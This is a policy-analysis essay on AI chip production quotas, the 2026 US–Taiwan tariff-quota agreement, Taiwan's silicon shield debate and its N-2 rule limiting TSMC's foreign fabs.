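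The best argument for guaranteeing quota to newcomers is that much of their current business comes from TSMC's shortage. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says that customers have booked TSMC's 2 nm capacity through 2028. Unmet demand for 3 nm wafers in 2026 may be about 600,000, more than all the wafers used for the largest designers' accelerators in 2025. A cap would ease that shortage for accelerators, leaving designers little reason to try other producers. CNAS also explains that chipmakers hesitate to build because they have lost money before when demand disappeared. A guaranteed quota would remove some of that risk, and the stalled construction at Taylor suggests that the risk matters.

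The same guarantee could remove the pressure to improve. Once TSMC has used up its quota, customers can't buy elsewhere, so a newcomer with poor yields could pass its costs on to them and stay in business. Samsung and Intel have both had some protection of this kind. Profits from memory chips have covered the losses of Samsung's foundry, and Intel's product division was a guaranteed customer for its fabs for decades. Both companies still fell behind TSMC, so volume alone is evidently not enough. The 1986 US–Japan chip agreement is a historical precedent for governments promising outsiders a share of a market.

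How much a newcomer would learn from AI quota also depends on what else it makes. Intel will learn far more about 18A from making 30,000 wafers a month of its own processors than it would from a few thousand wafers of accelerators. Samsung can learn from phone chips and Tesla's orders. Both would still need some practice with very large chips, which a modest quota could provide. Rapidus has no other products, so it would depend on the quota for much of its volume, but it is also the company most likely to waste it.

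### Redesigning a chip for another foundry

Samsung can't manufacture a chip from a layout made for TSMC, because each foundry gives designers its own process design kit, which specifies the shapes its machines can print and how the resulting transistors behave. A designer who changes foundries can keep the logical design but has to lay out the circuits again, replace the ready-made blocks that exist only for the old process, recheck the timing and power use, and pay for new masks and test chips.

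Tesla is doing this for AI5. It finished the design in April 2026, and the version for Samsung reached tape-out, when the finished layout goes to the fab, by July (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*). If the April design was the one for TSMC, the second version took about three months longer. That is probably close to the best case, because Tesla planned for two foundries from the start. A designer converting an existing TSMC chip would need more time.

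Companies rarely publish what it costs to redesign a chip for another foundry. If a redesign cost $300 million and the designer sold a million accelerators from the new foundry, it would add $300 to the cost of each, or 1% of a $30,000 price. If the designer sold only 100,000, it would add $3,000, or 10%, which is more than the extra wafer cost caused by a poor yield. Small quotas at several foundries are therefore the most expensive way to diversify. If Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon each had to use Samsung, Intel and Rapidus, they would need twelve redesigns.

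Designers also worry about upsetting TSMC. *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes an executive who told Reuters that a company that moved to Rapidus and failed "couldn't go back to TSMC". A quota could ease that fear, because TSMC could hardly punish customers for using a second foundry if the agreement prevented it from making all of their chips.

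### Engineers

In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude that new manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to bring the world's cumulative computing above 10³⁶ operations by 2034, because of a shortage of skilled people. They still consider a significant expansion from current levels plausible. Their limit applies to a growing industry, and a flat cap would remove most of that growth in AI chips. The cap would not necessarily free engineers for new fabs, though. Existing fabs would still need them for other chips, and an engineer who knows TSMC's process would have to learn a different one at Intel.

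Diversifying among companies takes more engineers than diversifying within TSMC. TSMC can send a team from Tainan to Phoenix to reproduce a process that already works. Samsung, Intel and Rapidus each have to solve their own yield problems, on their own machines and settings, without sharing solutions. Samsung is already hiring specialists in etching and ion implantation for its Taylor plant, along with instructors to train beginners. IBM was thought to have only about ten engineers at Rapidus's site in early 2026. Splitting a 30% quota equally among the three companies would give each about 3,300 wafers a month at 2025 volumes, but each would still need a full team to work on very large chips. Giving one company the whole 30% would let it learn faster and require fewer engineers in total, but if its process failed, there would be no alternative to TSMC.

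## The US–Taiwan tariff quotas of 2026

The United States has tried to attract chipmaking with tariff quotas, which limit duty-free imports rather than production. Under a January 2026 agreement, a Taiwanese company that builds a fab in the United States can import chips from Taiwan duty-free, up to a quota. The quotas have had little direct effect so far because, as of late November, the United States had not imposed the broad chip tariff from which they would give relief.

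### From 50-50 to 40%

In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told NewsNation that he had proposed a 50-50 split to Taiwan, with half of the chips Americans need made in the US and half in Taiwan. Cheng Li-chiun, the vice premier who led Taiwan's negotiators, said a few days later that her team had not discussed such a split and would not agree to one.

By January 2026 the United States was demanding 40%, but it was unclear what the 40% referred to. The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs* describes the goal as moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026), the goal is to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips with domestic production by the end of Trump's term. In February, Cheng called moving 40% of the island's capacity "impossible".

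These are very different demands. Suppose Taiwan makes 100 units of advanced chips and American buyers use 60 of them. Moving 40% of Taiwan's capacity would mean moving 40 units, while meeting 40% of American demand would take only 24. If demand is growing, new fabs could make those 24 units without Taiwan closing any of its own. The second version would probably meet Cheng's condition that investment in Taiwan keep growing too.

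### The January terms

The two sides signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) on 15 January through the offices that serve as their unofficial embassies. The terms are in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*. Taiwanese companies will make at least $250 billion of new direct investments in American chip, energy and AI production. Taiwan's government will guarantee at least $250 billion of credit to help more of its companies invest there. In return, the United States lowered its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15% and promised two concessions on future chip tariffs:

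- While a company is building new chip capacity in the United States, it may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity duty-free. It pays a reduced rate on anything above that.
- Once the plant is complete, the company may import 1.5 times its new American capacity duty-free.

The investment promise is loosely defined. Focus Taiwan reports that Cheng said Taiwan would guarantee "up to" $250 billion of credit, rather than "at least" that much, and that the MOU set no deadline for the investments. Chung and Ho (2026), in *Legislature may start trade pact review on March 12*, add that it doesn't specify how much any company must invest. Commerce calls the investments new, but Cheng said that the total reflected companies' existing plans. TSMC's $265 billion for Arizona already exceeds the whole commitment if older pledges count, but its pledges since January come to $100 billion.

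### How the quota works

For example, the owner of a plant planned for 100,000 wafers a year may import 250,000 wafers' worth of chips a year duty-free during construction and 150,000 afterwards.

| Illustration: wafers a year | Made in the US | Duty-free imports | Total without duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| During construction | 0 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| After completion | 100,000 | 150,000 | 250,000 |

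The allowance falls by the amount the new plant can make. If the plant runs at full capacity, the company can supply as many duty-free wafers as before, but 40% of them now come from the United States. That is the share Lutnick wanted, measured against American demand. Neither government has said whether the negotiators chose the multiples for this reason.

The same arithmetic probably explains an estimate by Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein. According to The Decoder, Li calculated that all of TSMC's exports from Taiwan would be duty-free once it had 40% of its capacity in the United States. Let u be the American share of a company's capacity and f the share of its Taiwanese output that it ships to the United States. The quota covers everything if

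1.5u ≥ f(1 − u), or u ≥ f / (1.5 + f)

If the company ships all of its Taiwanese output to the United States, f is 1 and u must be at least 40%. If it ships half, u must be at least 25%, and if it ships a tenth, about 6%.

The low end is more realistic for chips. In 聯合新聞網's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*, Taiwanese chipmakers say they mainly ship to assemblers, whose customers then work out the tariff on the finished product. The Decoder cites a Financial Times estimate that TSMC's plan to put 30% of its 2 nm and newer capacity in Arizona is only about 10% of its current total capacity. Even 10% would cover all its direct shipments if they were no more than a sixth of its Taiwanese output. A tariff on bare chips might therefore put little pressure on TSMC to build more, while one that also covered servers and phones would affect far more of its output.

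### Loopholes in the formula

The published terms don't define "capacity". If Commerce counts all wafers equally, a company could build a cheap plant for older chips in Texas and use the resulting quota to import 3 nm wafers that sell for several times as much. The terms also don't specify whether a processor made in Arizona counts against the quota when it returns from packaging in Taiwan. Focus Taiwan reported that Cheng said in May 2026 that the government would help companies negotiate their individual quotas and the products these would cover, so both were still unsettled four months after the signing.

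The larger allowance during construction also gives companies a reason to promise too much and finish late. A company that planned a 200,000-wafer plant but built one half that size would receive twice the allowance it should until the shortfall was discovered. Commerce would limit this by approving the construction period, and Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026) describes the preference as tied to verified capacity. A company could still keep its allowance high by starting a new plant whenever it finished one, which the US government would presumably welcome.

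### What the quota could be worth

Taiwan's cabinet says it has secured a maximum duty of 15% on chips above the quota, or less if the general American rate turns out lower. At the $18,000 wafer price used in the earlier illustrations, a 15% duty is $2,700 a wafer, so the quota for the completed plant would save up to $405 million a year. In the construction example for Arizona, the return on the extra capital came to about $3,100 a wafer, or $310 million a year for a plant of this size. The quota could cover that return and leave a little towards higher running costs, but only if the company used the whole quota and would otherwise have paid the full 15%.

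Lutnick has threatened a 100% tariff on companies that build nothing in the United States. That threat gives a Taiwanese company a strong reason to build something there, but once the company qualifies for the 15% rate, it has a much weaker reason to build more.

For AI accelerators, the result depends heavily on whether customs officers value the silicon or the finished product. A 15% duty costs $90 per accelerator if it applies only to the silicon, assuming 30 good processors per wafer, and $4,500 if it applies to a finished $30,000 accelerator. Making the processor in Arizona probably adds less than $300, so a duty on finished accelerators would easily justify the move if using an American-made processor were enough to avoid it.

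### The state of US chip tariffs

The chip tariffs are based on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the president to restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in April 2025 and reported to Trump that December. It found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions On Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026).

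On 14 January 2026, the day before the MOU, Trump imposed a 25% duty on a small group of AI chips. Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* (2026) explains that the duty covers chips within two narrow bands of computing performance and memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 falls into one of them. Chips for large American data centres, research, repairs, start-ups, government, and most consumer and industrial products are exempt. Because so many American uses are exempt, the duty must fall mainly on chips that pass through the United States to other countries, so it gives American AI companies hardly any reason to ask TSMC for chips made in Arizona.

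Trump's proclamation also described a second phase, with wider tariffs and relief for companies that invest in the United States. Lutnick was still preparing it in September. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that he promised a "targeted" policy under which companies that produce in the United States would pay nothing. 聯合新聞網's *美232半導體關稅？經部：台美 MOU 預先獲最惠待遇* (2026) reports that Taiwan's economics ministry said on 26 November that Washington had not yet proposed the tariff.

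Washington has also kept chips out of its other new tariffs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs, including the general rate in the Taiwan deal, but the ruling did not affect Section 232. Trump has been replacing the lost tariffs under other laws, and on 25 November the US Trade Representative (USTR) proposed new ones on 14 economies that it accuses of creating excess manufacturing capacity. The rate for Taiwan would be up to 15%, or 25% if USTR decides that Taiwan has not kept its commitments, according to the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't* reports that chips, servers and most chipmaking machines would be exempt. USTR will hold hearings in January 2027.

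The exemption is surprising because USTR used Taiwan's chip industry as one of its main examples of excess capacity. 聯合新聞網's *一文看懂美對台301產能過剩調查* (2026) reports that USTR cited the concentration of world capacity in Taiwan and TSMC's continued expansion. The most likely explanation is that American companies need the chips now and can't get enough elsewhere. The same shortage makes a broad Section 232 tariff harder for Washington to impose, which may be why it has taken so long.

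### Ratification in Taiwan

Taiwan has two agreements with Washington. The MOU contains the investment pledge and the chip tariff quotas. The Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, signed on 12 February, covers the general tariff and Taiwan's concessions on American cars, beef and other goods. *Opposition parties vow strict review of Taiwan-U.S. trade deal* (Wang, 2026) reports that the trade agreement needs the approval of the legislature, which the opposition controls.

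The cabinet presented the MOU as a victory, saying Taiwan was the first country to secure the most favourable Section 232 treatment for its chip suppliers, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The largest opposition party, the Kuomintang, expressed "grave concerns" about the trade agreement, chiefly about food safety and workers facing American competition. It also objected to a clause that would commit Taiwan to spending at least 3% of GDP on defence. Even so, Chung and Ho's sources expected the opposition to approve the agreement, because Trump had just raised tariffs on South Korea from 15% to 25% after its parliament was slow to ratify a similar deal.

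The Supreme Court's ruling then disrupted the timetable. The cabinet had planned to send both documents to the legislature, but in early March it was still waiting for Washington to confirm the status of the trade agreement, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal still awaiting U.S. notification* (2026). In late July the tariff cuts for American cars were still stalled in legislative review (Shu, *Taiwan-US tariff talks stall as July 24 deadline threatens auto supply chains*, 2026), so Taiwan had not fully carried out its side. Washington carried out part of its side at the end of May, when it formally capped Section 232 duties on Taiwanese car parts and timber at 15%, as the MOU required.

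### Has production moved?

The agreement can't yet have moved any production. By C.C. Wei's figures, a fab started after January 2026 would reach mass production between 2029 and 2031. By 2024, TSMC had already planned its first three Arizona fabs, so their output shouldn't be credited to the tariff quotas.

Trump's claim in mid-2026 that the United States would soon have 50% of the world's chip capacity therefore looks far too optimistic. Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, answered on 2 July that the United States was unlikely to match even TSMC's capacity in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026). Under the 80–20 split that his ministry forecasts for 2036, American output would still have to quadruple to match Taiwan's, even if Taiwan added no more capacity.

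The agreement may have changed plans for later fabs. TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona pledge in July 2026, six months after the MOU. Its growing investment in the United States has three plausible explanations.

The timing gives the tariff explanation some support. TSMC's two largest increases, of $100 billion each, both came after Trump returned to office and threatened chip tariffs. But TSMC had already pledged $65 billion by 2024, when there was no such threat and the US government was offering grants. Tariff threats also can't explain why TSMC decided to make 3 nm chips in Japan, which offers subsidies and has no comparable tariff.

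**Customer demand.** TSMC gives this reason, though it would do so even if it were responding to threats, to avoid looking as though it had been forced. But the shortage of its chips is real, and it is expanding in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan at the same time. Other suppliers have also found customers for American production. GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese maker of blank wafers, won a ten-year contract with Micron, the largest in its history, partly because it has a plant in Texas. Fear of future tariffs may have contributed to that demand, so the first two explanations are hard to separate.

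Taiwan is crowded and imports nearly all its energy. In 2023 TSMC gave up a planned site in Longtan, in northern Taiwan, after residents opposed the use of their land. The Stimson Center expects Taiwan to have trouble finding enough energy and fresh water for its planned AI data centres, which would compete with fabs for both. These shortages have not stopped TSMC from starting 13 new plants in Taiwan, but they could matter more in the 2030s.

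Demand probably explains most of TSMC's investment, while political pressure helps explain why so much of it goes to Arizona. Without the boom in AI chips, the same tariffs might have produced a much smaller fab programme, or the same announcements followed by long delays. A production cap could have the same effect because it would remove much of that demand.

### Tariff quotas and production quotas

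The tariff quota doesn't require Taiwan to make fewer chips. Each unit of completed capacity in Arizona allows a company to import 1.5 units from Taiwan duty-free, so a company that wants to sell more Taiwanese chips to Americans has a reason to build in both places. Under a flat production cap, Arizona's extra quota would come out of Taiwan's. Taiwan rejected the 50-50 split and accepted a formula that doesn't limit its own output, and its exports rose 47.7% in the first ten months of 2026. So its consent to the MOU is poor evidence that it would consent to losing production quota.

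A tariff quota is also less strict than a production quota. A company that exceeds a tariff quota pays a duty, which its customers will cover if the chips are scarce enough, while exceeding a production quota breaks the agreement. Customs officers can enforce a tariff quota using shipping records and occasional checks on American plants, but a production quota requires inspectors at every fab or packaging plant that makes AI chips.

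The United States could impose the tariff quota without agreement from China or Japan because it buys so many of the chips. The quota rewards only fabs in the United States, so TSMC's fab in Kumamoto earns none, even though it would keep working during many possible blockades of Taiwan. A production agreement could reward fabs in several countries, but all of their governments, and probably Beijing, would have to accept how it divided production.

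A single buyer can also change its policy. Trump's term ends in January 2029, before a fab started under the MOU is likely to reach mass production, so the 1.5 multiple will depend mostly on his successors. USTR's proposed 25% rate for Taiwan shows that Washington can reopen the terms sooner. Fabs run for decades, so a long treaty would give companies more assurance when deciding where to build, if governments could negotiate one.

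The US government has recently come closer to opposing foreign chip production itself. In its November findings on South Korea, USTR complained that the South Korean government was pressing chipmakers to expand at home and warned of a possible memory chip glut, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea's chip expansion*. USTR head Jamieson Greer said that such policies increased supply abroad without increasing consumption there. USTR has proposed tariffs on other South Korean goods in response, but no limit on how many chips South Korea may make.

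## Taiwan's silicon shield and its technology rule

Losing production quota would cost Taiwan money, and some people argue it would also make the island less safe. They think the world's need for Taiwanese chips deters an attack on Taiwan and gives other countries a reason to defend it, an argument known as the silicon shield. Taiwan's government limits how advanced TSMC's fabs abroad may be, partly to preserve that need.

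### Addison's two claims

The phrase "silicon shield" comes from the journalist Craig Addison. In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, Addison (2000) claimed that China would "think long and hard" before attacking, because a war would disrupt the world's computer industry. He also claimed that American dependence on Taiwanese hardware made US military action to defend the island "highly probable". By May 2001 he was more confident, writing in the Taipei Times that China's "hands are tied" and that American intervention was "certain".

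Addison was writing about Taiwan's computer hardware industry, then the world's third largest, rather than leading-edge chips, and he listed the computer makers Acer and Quanta alongside TSMC. He argued that China's president, Jiang Zemin, had trained as an engineer and would understand the damage to the world economy, but he said little about whether China itself needed Taiwanese products. Later versions of the argument put more weight on China's own losses. Hsieh (2019), for example, summarises the first claim as a disincentive for China to hurt its own economy.

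If Beijing expects the United States to fight to protect its chip supply, Beijing has a reason not to attack Taiwan even if Chinese companies need nothing from the island.

### Does China need the chips?

China would lose a great deal in a war, and Bloomberg estimates that even a blockade would hurt its economy almost three times as much as America's. But lost chips account for only part of these losses, and most of those chips are for phones, computers and cars.

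For AI chips, China's dependence is much weaker. Hart (2026), in *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race*, writes that US export controls stop TSMC from making leading-edge chips for China's largest technology companies, which have to use the Chinese foundry SMIC instead. Hart puts SMIC's best stable process one to two generations behind TSMC. This seems to understate the gap, since SMIC's process is usually classed as 7 nm and TSMC has since moved through 5 nm and 3 nm to 2 nm. But Chinese companies that already can't buy from TSMC would lose nothing more if its fabs stopped. A blockade could even improve China's relative position in AI.

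The export controls therefore weaken the first claim for the chips that a production cap would cover. China's dependence on Taiwan for other chips should also shrink as its fabs expand, but China's capacity for logic chips below 20 nm is still only about a quarter of Taiwan's, according to OECD figures.

Some people doubt that chips matter much to Beijing either way. China claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC was founded in 1987, and its leaders describe unification as a question of sovereignty. If they decided that Taiwan was about to become permanently independent, they might accept a deep recession to prevent it, though this is hard to tell from outside. A Taipei Times review of Addison's later documentary complained that it had no insight from Beijing, and the wider debate has much the same gap. Economic estimates of China's losses don't show how its leaders weigh them.

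### Would the United States fight for the chips?

The United States clearly needs Taiwan's chips, but that is only a reason to fight if fighting would save them.

Addison compared Taiwan to Kuwait, which an American-led force liberated from Iraq in 1991, in his view mainly to protect the oil supply. But Kuwaiti oil production recovered within about two years, even though retreating Iraqi troops had set fire to hundreds of wells, while a destroyed fab would take three to five years to replace. China also has nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not. By Bloomberg's estimates, fighting China would cost the American economy about twice as much as a blockade. A president who cared only about chips might therefore prefer to negotiate, perhaps by pressing Taipei to give Beijing some of what it wanted.

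The United States has reasons to defend Taiwan besides chips. It sent warships to the area during the crises of the 1950s, when Taiwan had no chip industry, and two aircraft carrier groups in 1996, when TSMC was nine years old. Addison took the 1996 deployment as a sign that Washington would protect Taiwan's exports, but US concern for its allies and its position in Asia explains the deployment at least as well.

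Some American politicians tie their support for Taiwan to chips. In 2023 Vivek Ramaswamy, then a Republican presidential candidate, said he would defend Taiwan until the United States had semiconductor independence, which he hoped to reach by 2028. After the January 2026 trade deal, Howard Lutnick called President Trump the key to protecting Taiwan and said "they need to make him happy", according to Newsmax. Dependence on Taiwan's chips probably makes American intervention somewhat more likely, but far from certain.

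### Does moving fabs abroad weaken the shield?

Many people in Taiwan worry that moving chip production abroad weakens the shield. The Stimson Center reports that talk of the island's fate becoming unimportant once production has moved "deeply unsettles its citizens". Such talk also helps Taiwanese politicians who are sceptical of the United States or friendly to Beijing. Newsmax quotes Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, who thinks the shield is "fracturing in multiple different ways" as TSMC expands abroad.

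The Stimson Center adds that Washington's forceful approach has reduced Taiwanese people's trust in the United States. This does not show that most Taiwanese oppose fabs abroad, since someone could distrust Washington and still want TSMC to build near its customers, or accept the fabs in return for American weapons.

Others think the fabs in Arizona and Japan do Taiwan little harm. The Stimson Center expects demand to grow so fast that Taiwan keeps its strategic advantages. It also thinks the United States would need decades to develop similar strengths. Haver Analytics' *From Foundries to Fortunes* (2026) calls the foreign fabs extensions of Taiwan's production model because research, trial runs and the most advanced know-how stay on the island. These arguments are persuasive when the market is growing but much weaker under a flat cap.

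Concentration may also make Taiwan less safe. If nearly all accelerators come from one island, China can threaten the whole AI industry by holding up a few cargoes in a customs quarantine. Beijing would not have this leverage if other fabs could fill the gap. Washington also has a reason to avoid any confrontation that might stop the fabs, including one in which Taiwan needs its help. The Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations*, from a working group on chips and Taiwan's security, describes American production as an insurance policy against a blockade or attack. It recommends subsidising only a modest amount of new capacity, since even small additions would be extremely valuable in a crisis.

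Both arguments can be correct if applied to different crises. Concentrating chip production in Taiwan makes a full invasion more harmful to everyone, including China, which may help to deter one. In a limited quarantine, the same concentration lets China do a lot of damage with little force.

An AI quota would change either effect only modestly, because the world would still depend on Taiwan almost as much for phone and computer processors. But American officials may care more about accelerators than about phones, so the effect on American policy could be larger than one would expect from the wafer count.

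### The "Broken Nest" proposal

In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed making the shield more explicit. Their article "Broken Nest", in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, takes its title from a Chinese saying that no egg stays whole when the nest is overturned. They doubted that the United States could keep deterring China by promising to defeat an invasion, so they suggested that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded, ideally using a system that would trigger automatically, and plan to evacuate its most skilled engineers. If China then took the island, it would not gain Taiwan's most valuable industry and would have no Taiwanese chips for years.

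Taiwanese officials rejected the idea of destroying the island's chip fabs. In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, told legislators there was no need to blow them up, because they could not run without foreign equipment such as ASML's lithography machines. When the American congressman Seth Moulton mentioned the idea in 2023, Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the armed forces would not let anyone destroy Taiwan's facilities.

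The threat is also hard to believe, because a government that had lost the war would be destroying its own citizens' jobs and savings after the threat had already failed. An automatic trigger is meant to solve this problem, but it could go off by mistake or through sabotage. And if the fabs were certain to be destroyed, the United States would have one less reason to intervene, so strengthening Addison's first claim this way would weaken the second.

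The proposal assumes that China wants the fabs, and there is a little evidence that some Chinese strategists do. In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a Chinese state think tank, said that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. But she was not speaking for the government. A threat to destroy the fabs would also do little to deter a blockade, because a blockade doesn't require China to capture anything.

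### The N-2 rule

Under Taiwan's N-2 rule, TSMC's fabs abroad should use processes at least two generations behind its newest process in Taiwan (the "N"). The rule appears to be a policy that the economics ministry applies when it reviews investments, rather than a statutory limit.

Its legal basis is Article 22 of the Industrial Innovation Statute, which the legislature amended in April 2025. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Industrial Innovation Statute* (2025) requires companies to get the ministry's approval before certain foreign investments, depending on the country, the technology or the amount. The ministry can refuse, or attach conditions, if an investment:

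- affects national security
- harms Taiwan's economic development
- affects the government's compliance with international agreements
- comes from a company with a serious unresolved labour dispute.

The article doesn't mention process generations. It leaves the details to the ministry's regulations, and its starting date to the cabinet.

Before the 2025 amendment, Article 22 required approval for foreign investments above NT$1.5 billion (about $46 million), according to the Taipei Times. *Corporate Double Exposure* (Lee, 2025) traces the approach to 2002 guidelines under which a task force reviewed chip investments in mainland China. It describes the amendment as a change from monitoring capital to approving investments according to their risks, with penalties for companies that don't comply.

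The number of generations by which foreign fabs must lag has changed at least once. In November 2024 J.W. Kuo, then economics minister, said that Taiwan's rules "currently" stopped TSMC from making 2 nm chips abroad, as the Taipei Times reported. When the amendment passed, Premier Cho Jung-tai described an "N minus 1" rule aimed at TSMC, which would have let foreign fabs run one generation behind, according to heise online's *Now official*. The rule was expected to take effect by the end of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*. 3DTested's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*, citing Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA), then reported that officials were considering N-2 instead.

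It is unclear when N-2 formally replaced N-1, or whether it has done so in a published regulation. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reports that after TSMC announced an extra $100 billion for Arizona in July 2026, the government promised only to keep the company's "most advanced technology" in Taiwan, which is consistent with either rule.

### Does Arizona comply?

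The answer depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC's 1.6 nm process, A16, uses much the same transistors as its 2 nm process but moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, so it could count as a new generation or as a version of 2 nm. The table is based on the assumptions that TSMC will be making 1.6 nm chips in Taiwan by the time the second Arizona fab opens, and that its 1.4 nm process, due in 2028 according to Focus Taiwan, will start production before the third Arizona fab and the second Kumamoto fab do.

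| Fab and process | Start | Newest process in Taiwan by then | Generations behind, if 1.6 nm is new | Generations behind, if 1.6 nm is a version of 2 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona 1, 4 nm | late 2024 | 3 nm | 1 | 1 |
| Arizona 2, 3 nm | third quarter of 2027 | 1.6 nm | 2 | 1 |
| Arizona 3, 2 nm | 2028 at the earliest | 1.4 nm | 2 | 1 |
| Arizona 3, 1.6 nm | no separate date | 1.4 nm | 1 | 1 |
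| Kumamoto 2, 3 nm | 2028 | 1.4 nm | 3 | 2 |

Everything in the table complies with N-1, but only the Kumamoto fab complies comfortably with N-2. The first Arizona fab opened too early under N-2, though it has been two generations behind since TSMC began making 2 nm chips in Taiwan. The next two fabs comply only if the government counts 1.6 nm as a new generation. Making 1.6 nm chips in Arizona would break N-2 either way, unless TSMC waited until it had a process newer than 1.4 nm in Taiwan.

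The ministry's investment review body decides case by case and has so far let TSMC's plans go ahead. On 2 July 2026 it approved $20 billion for fabs and advanced packaging plants in Arizona, according to CNA's *經部投審司：核准台積電增資美國子公司200億美元建晶圓廠* (2026). This was its sixth approval for TSMC's American subsidiary and brought the total to $44 billion. UDN's *投審會核准台積電300億美元投資案* reports that in March it had approved a plan to make 15,000 wafers a month at 3 nm in Kumamoto. The four largest AI chip designers used a little over twice that many wafers worldwide in 2025.

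Taipei has approved $44 billion, about a sixth of TSMC's $265 billion pledge, so it can still delay or refuse most of the Arizona plan. Some legislators want closer scrutiny. SETN's *台積電加碼赴美惹「掏空台灣」疑慮！龔明鑫掛「這1」保證* (2026) reports that Lu Yu-ling, of the opposition Kuomintang, asked whether TSMC had applied for approval of its latest $100 billion, amid worries about "hollowing out" Taiwan. A refusal seems unlikely while Washington can threaten higher tariffs, but the ministry could slow the newest fabs by enforcing the rule strictly.

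The rule would not stop a quota from moving most of today's AI chip production, because current accelerators use 3 to 5 nm processes. It would start to matter when designers move to 2 nm and newer processes. If the quota counted chips, TSMC's foreign fabs could then still meet it with less powerful chips, while Taiwan made the more powerful ones. The rule doesn't apply to Samsung, Intel or Rapidus. As reported, it also covers only wafer processes, so it would not necessarily hold back the packaging plants that diversification needs most.

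Article 22 also applies after a fab has opened. If an investment abroad later harms national security or the economy, the ministry can order the company to correct the problem or, in serious cases, to withdraw. Taiwan's government is very unlikely to order TSMC out of Arizona today. But if China took control of that government, it might try to use the same power to close the fabs that were meant to replace Taiwan's. The US and Japanese governments would presumably refuse to allow this, though TSMC's engineers and suppliers in Taiwan might no longer be able to help the fabs.

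### What Taiwan has at stake

Taiwan's chip industry had an output of about $165 billion in 2024, equivalent to 21% of GDP, according to Haver Analytics. The comparison overstates the industry's share because output includes the cost of imported materials, whereas GDP counts only the value added in Taiwan. Foundries such as TSMC accounted for an estimated 63% of the industry's output in 2025, up from 41.5% in 2014, so Taiwan now depends more heavily on them.

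Chips make up roughly a third of Taiwan's goods exports. The industry employs about 300,000 people, under 3% of the workforce, though many more work for its suppliers or serve its well-paid staff. It also uses a lot of electricity, so moving some production abroad would slightly ease pressure on the grid, one of the few direct benefits Taiwan could expect.

An AI quota would put only part of this at risk. Suppose Taiwan's quota fell from 90 units to 68, a loss of 24%. The four largest designers used about 400,000 wafers in 2025. At $18,000 a wafer, losing 24% of those sales would cost about $1.8 billion a year, or 0.2% of Taiwan's 2024 GDP. This estimate is low because it leaves out packaging and the growth in demand since 2025. A high estimate applies Haver's forecast that AI processors will reach about 20% of TSMC's sales by 2028 to the company's expected 2026 revenue of $176 billion. Taiwan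 would then lose about $8.6 billion a year, or 1.1% of GDP, if all of those chips would otherwise have been made on the island.

TSMC could recover some of the money by using the spare wafer capacity for phone and computer processors, which are also in short supply. Reusing the packaging lines would be harder because they are used for little else. But each unit of quota would probably be worth more than a unit of production is today, because a cap would make accelerators scarce and raise their price.

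The loss would also depend on who received the quota. If TSMC made the 22 units in Arizona, its shareholders would keep most of the profit, while Taiwan would lose wages, orders for local suppliers and some tax. If Samsung or Intel made them, TSMC's shareholders would lose that profit too. Taiwan's government would therefore have a good reason to prefer that the quota go to TSMC's foreign fabs, even though the world would still depend on one company.

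### Why Taiwan might refuse

Economics minister Kung Ming-hsin said in January that chipmakers needed "a moderate global footprint" to serve local orders, but that Taiwan would remain the centre of production, according to Newsmax. Under a flat cap, any quota moved abroad would be a fixed annual loss for Taiwan until the parties changed the shares. Taipei would give up income, and perhaps some protection, mainly to make other countries' supply safer.

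Taiwan might agree in return for money. On the estimates above, $2–9 billion a year would cover the lost sales, and the lost profit would be smaller. Buyers of accelerators could probably afford that. But money would not reduce the fear of abandonment, so Taiwan would probably ask for security commitments as well.

Security guarantees would be much harder to provide. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980. American law provides for selling the island defensive weapons but does not commit the United States to defend it. China would have to sign any agreement that capped AI chip production worldwide, and it would not sign one that included an American guarantee for Taiwan. Washington would therefore have to make the promise separately, and a later president could drop it. Taiwan could not recover its lost production as easily, because the new fabs abroad would already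 be running. Taipei would be safer giving up quota in stages, as weapons arrived or payments were made.

Taiwan's uncertain standing as a treaty party is another obstacle, though there are ways around it when China is not involved. In January 2026 Taiwan endorsed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, through a joint statement with the United States. It was still not among the 14 signatories in April, according to the Stimson Center. An agreement that included China would need a more delicate arrangement, and China might insist on speaking for Taiwan.

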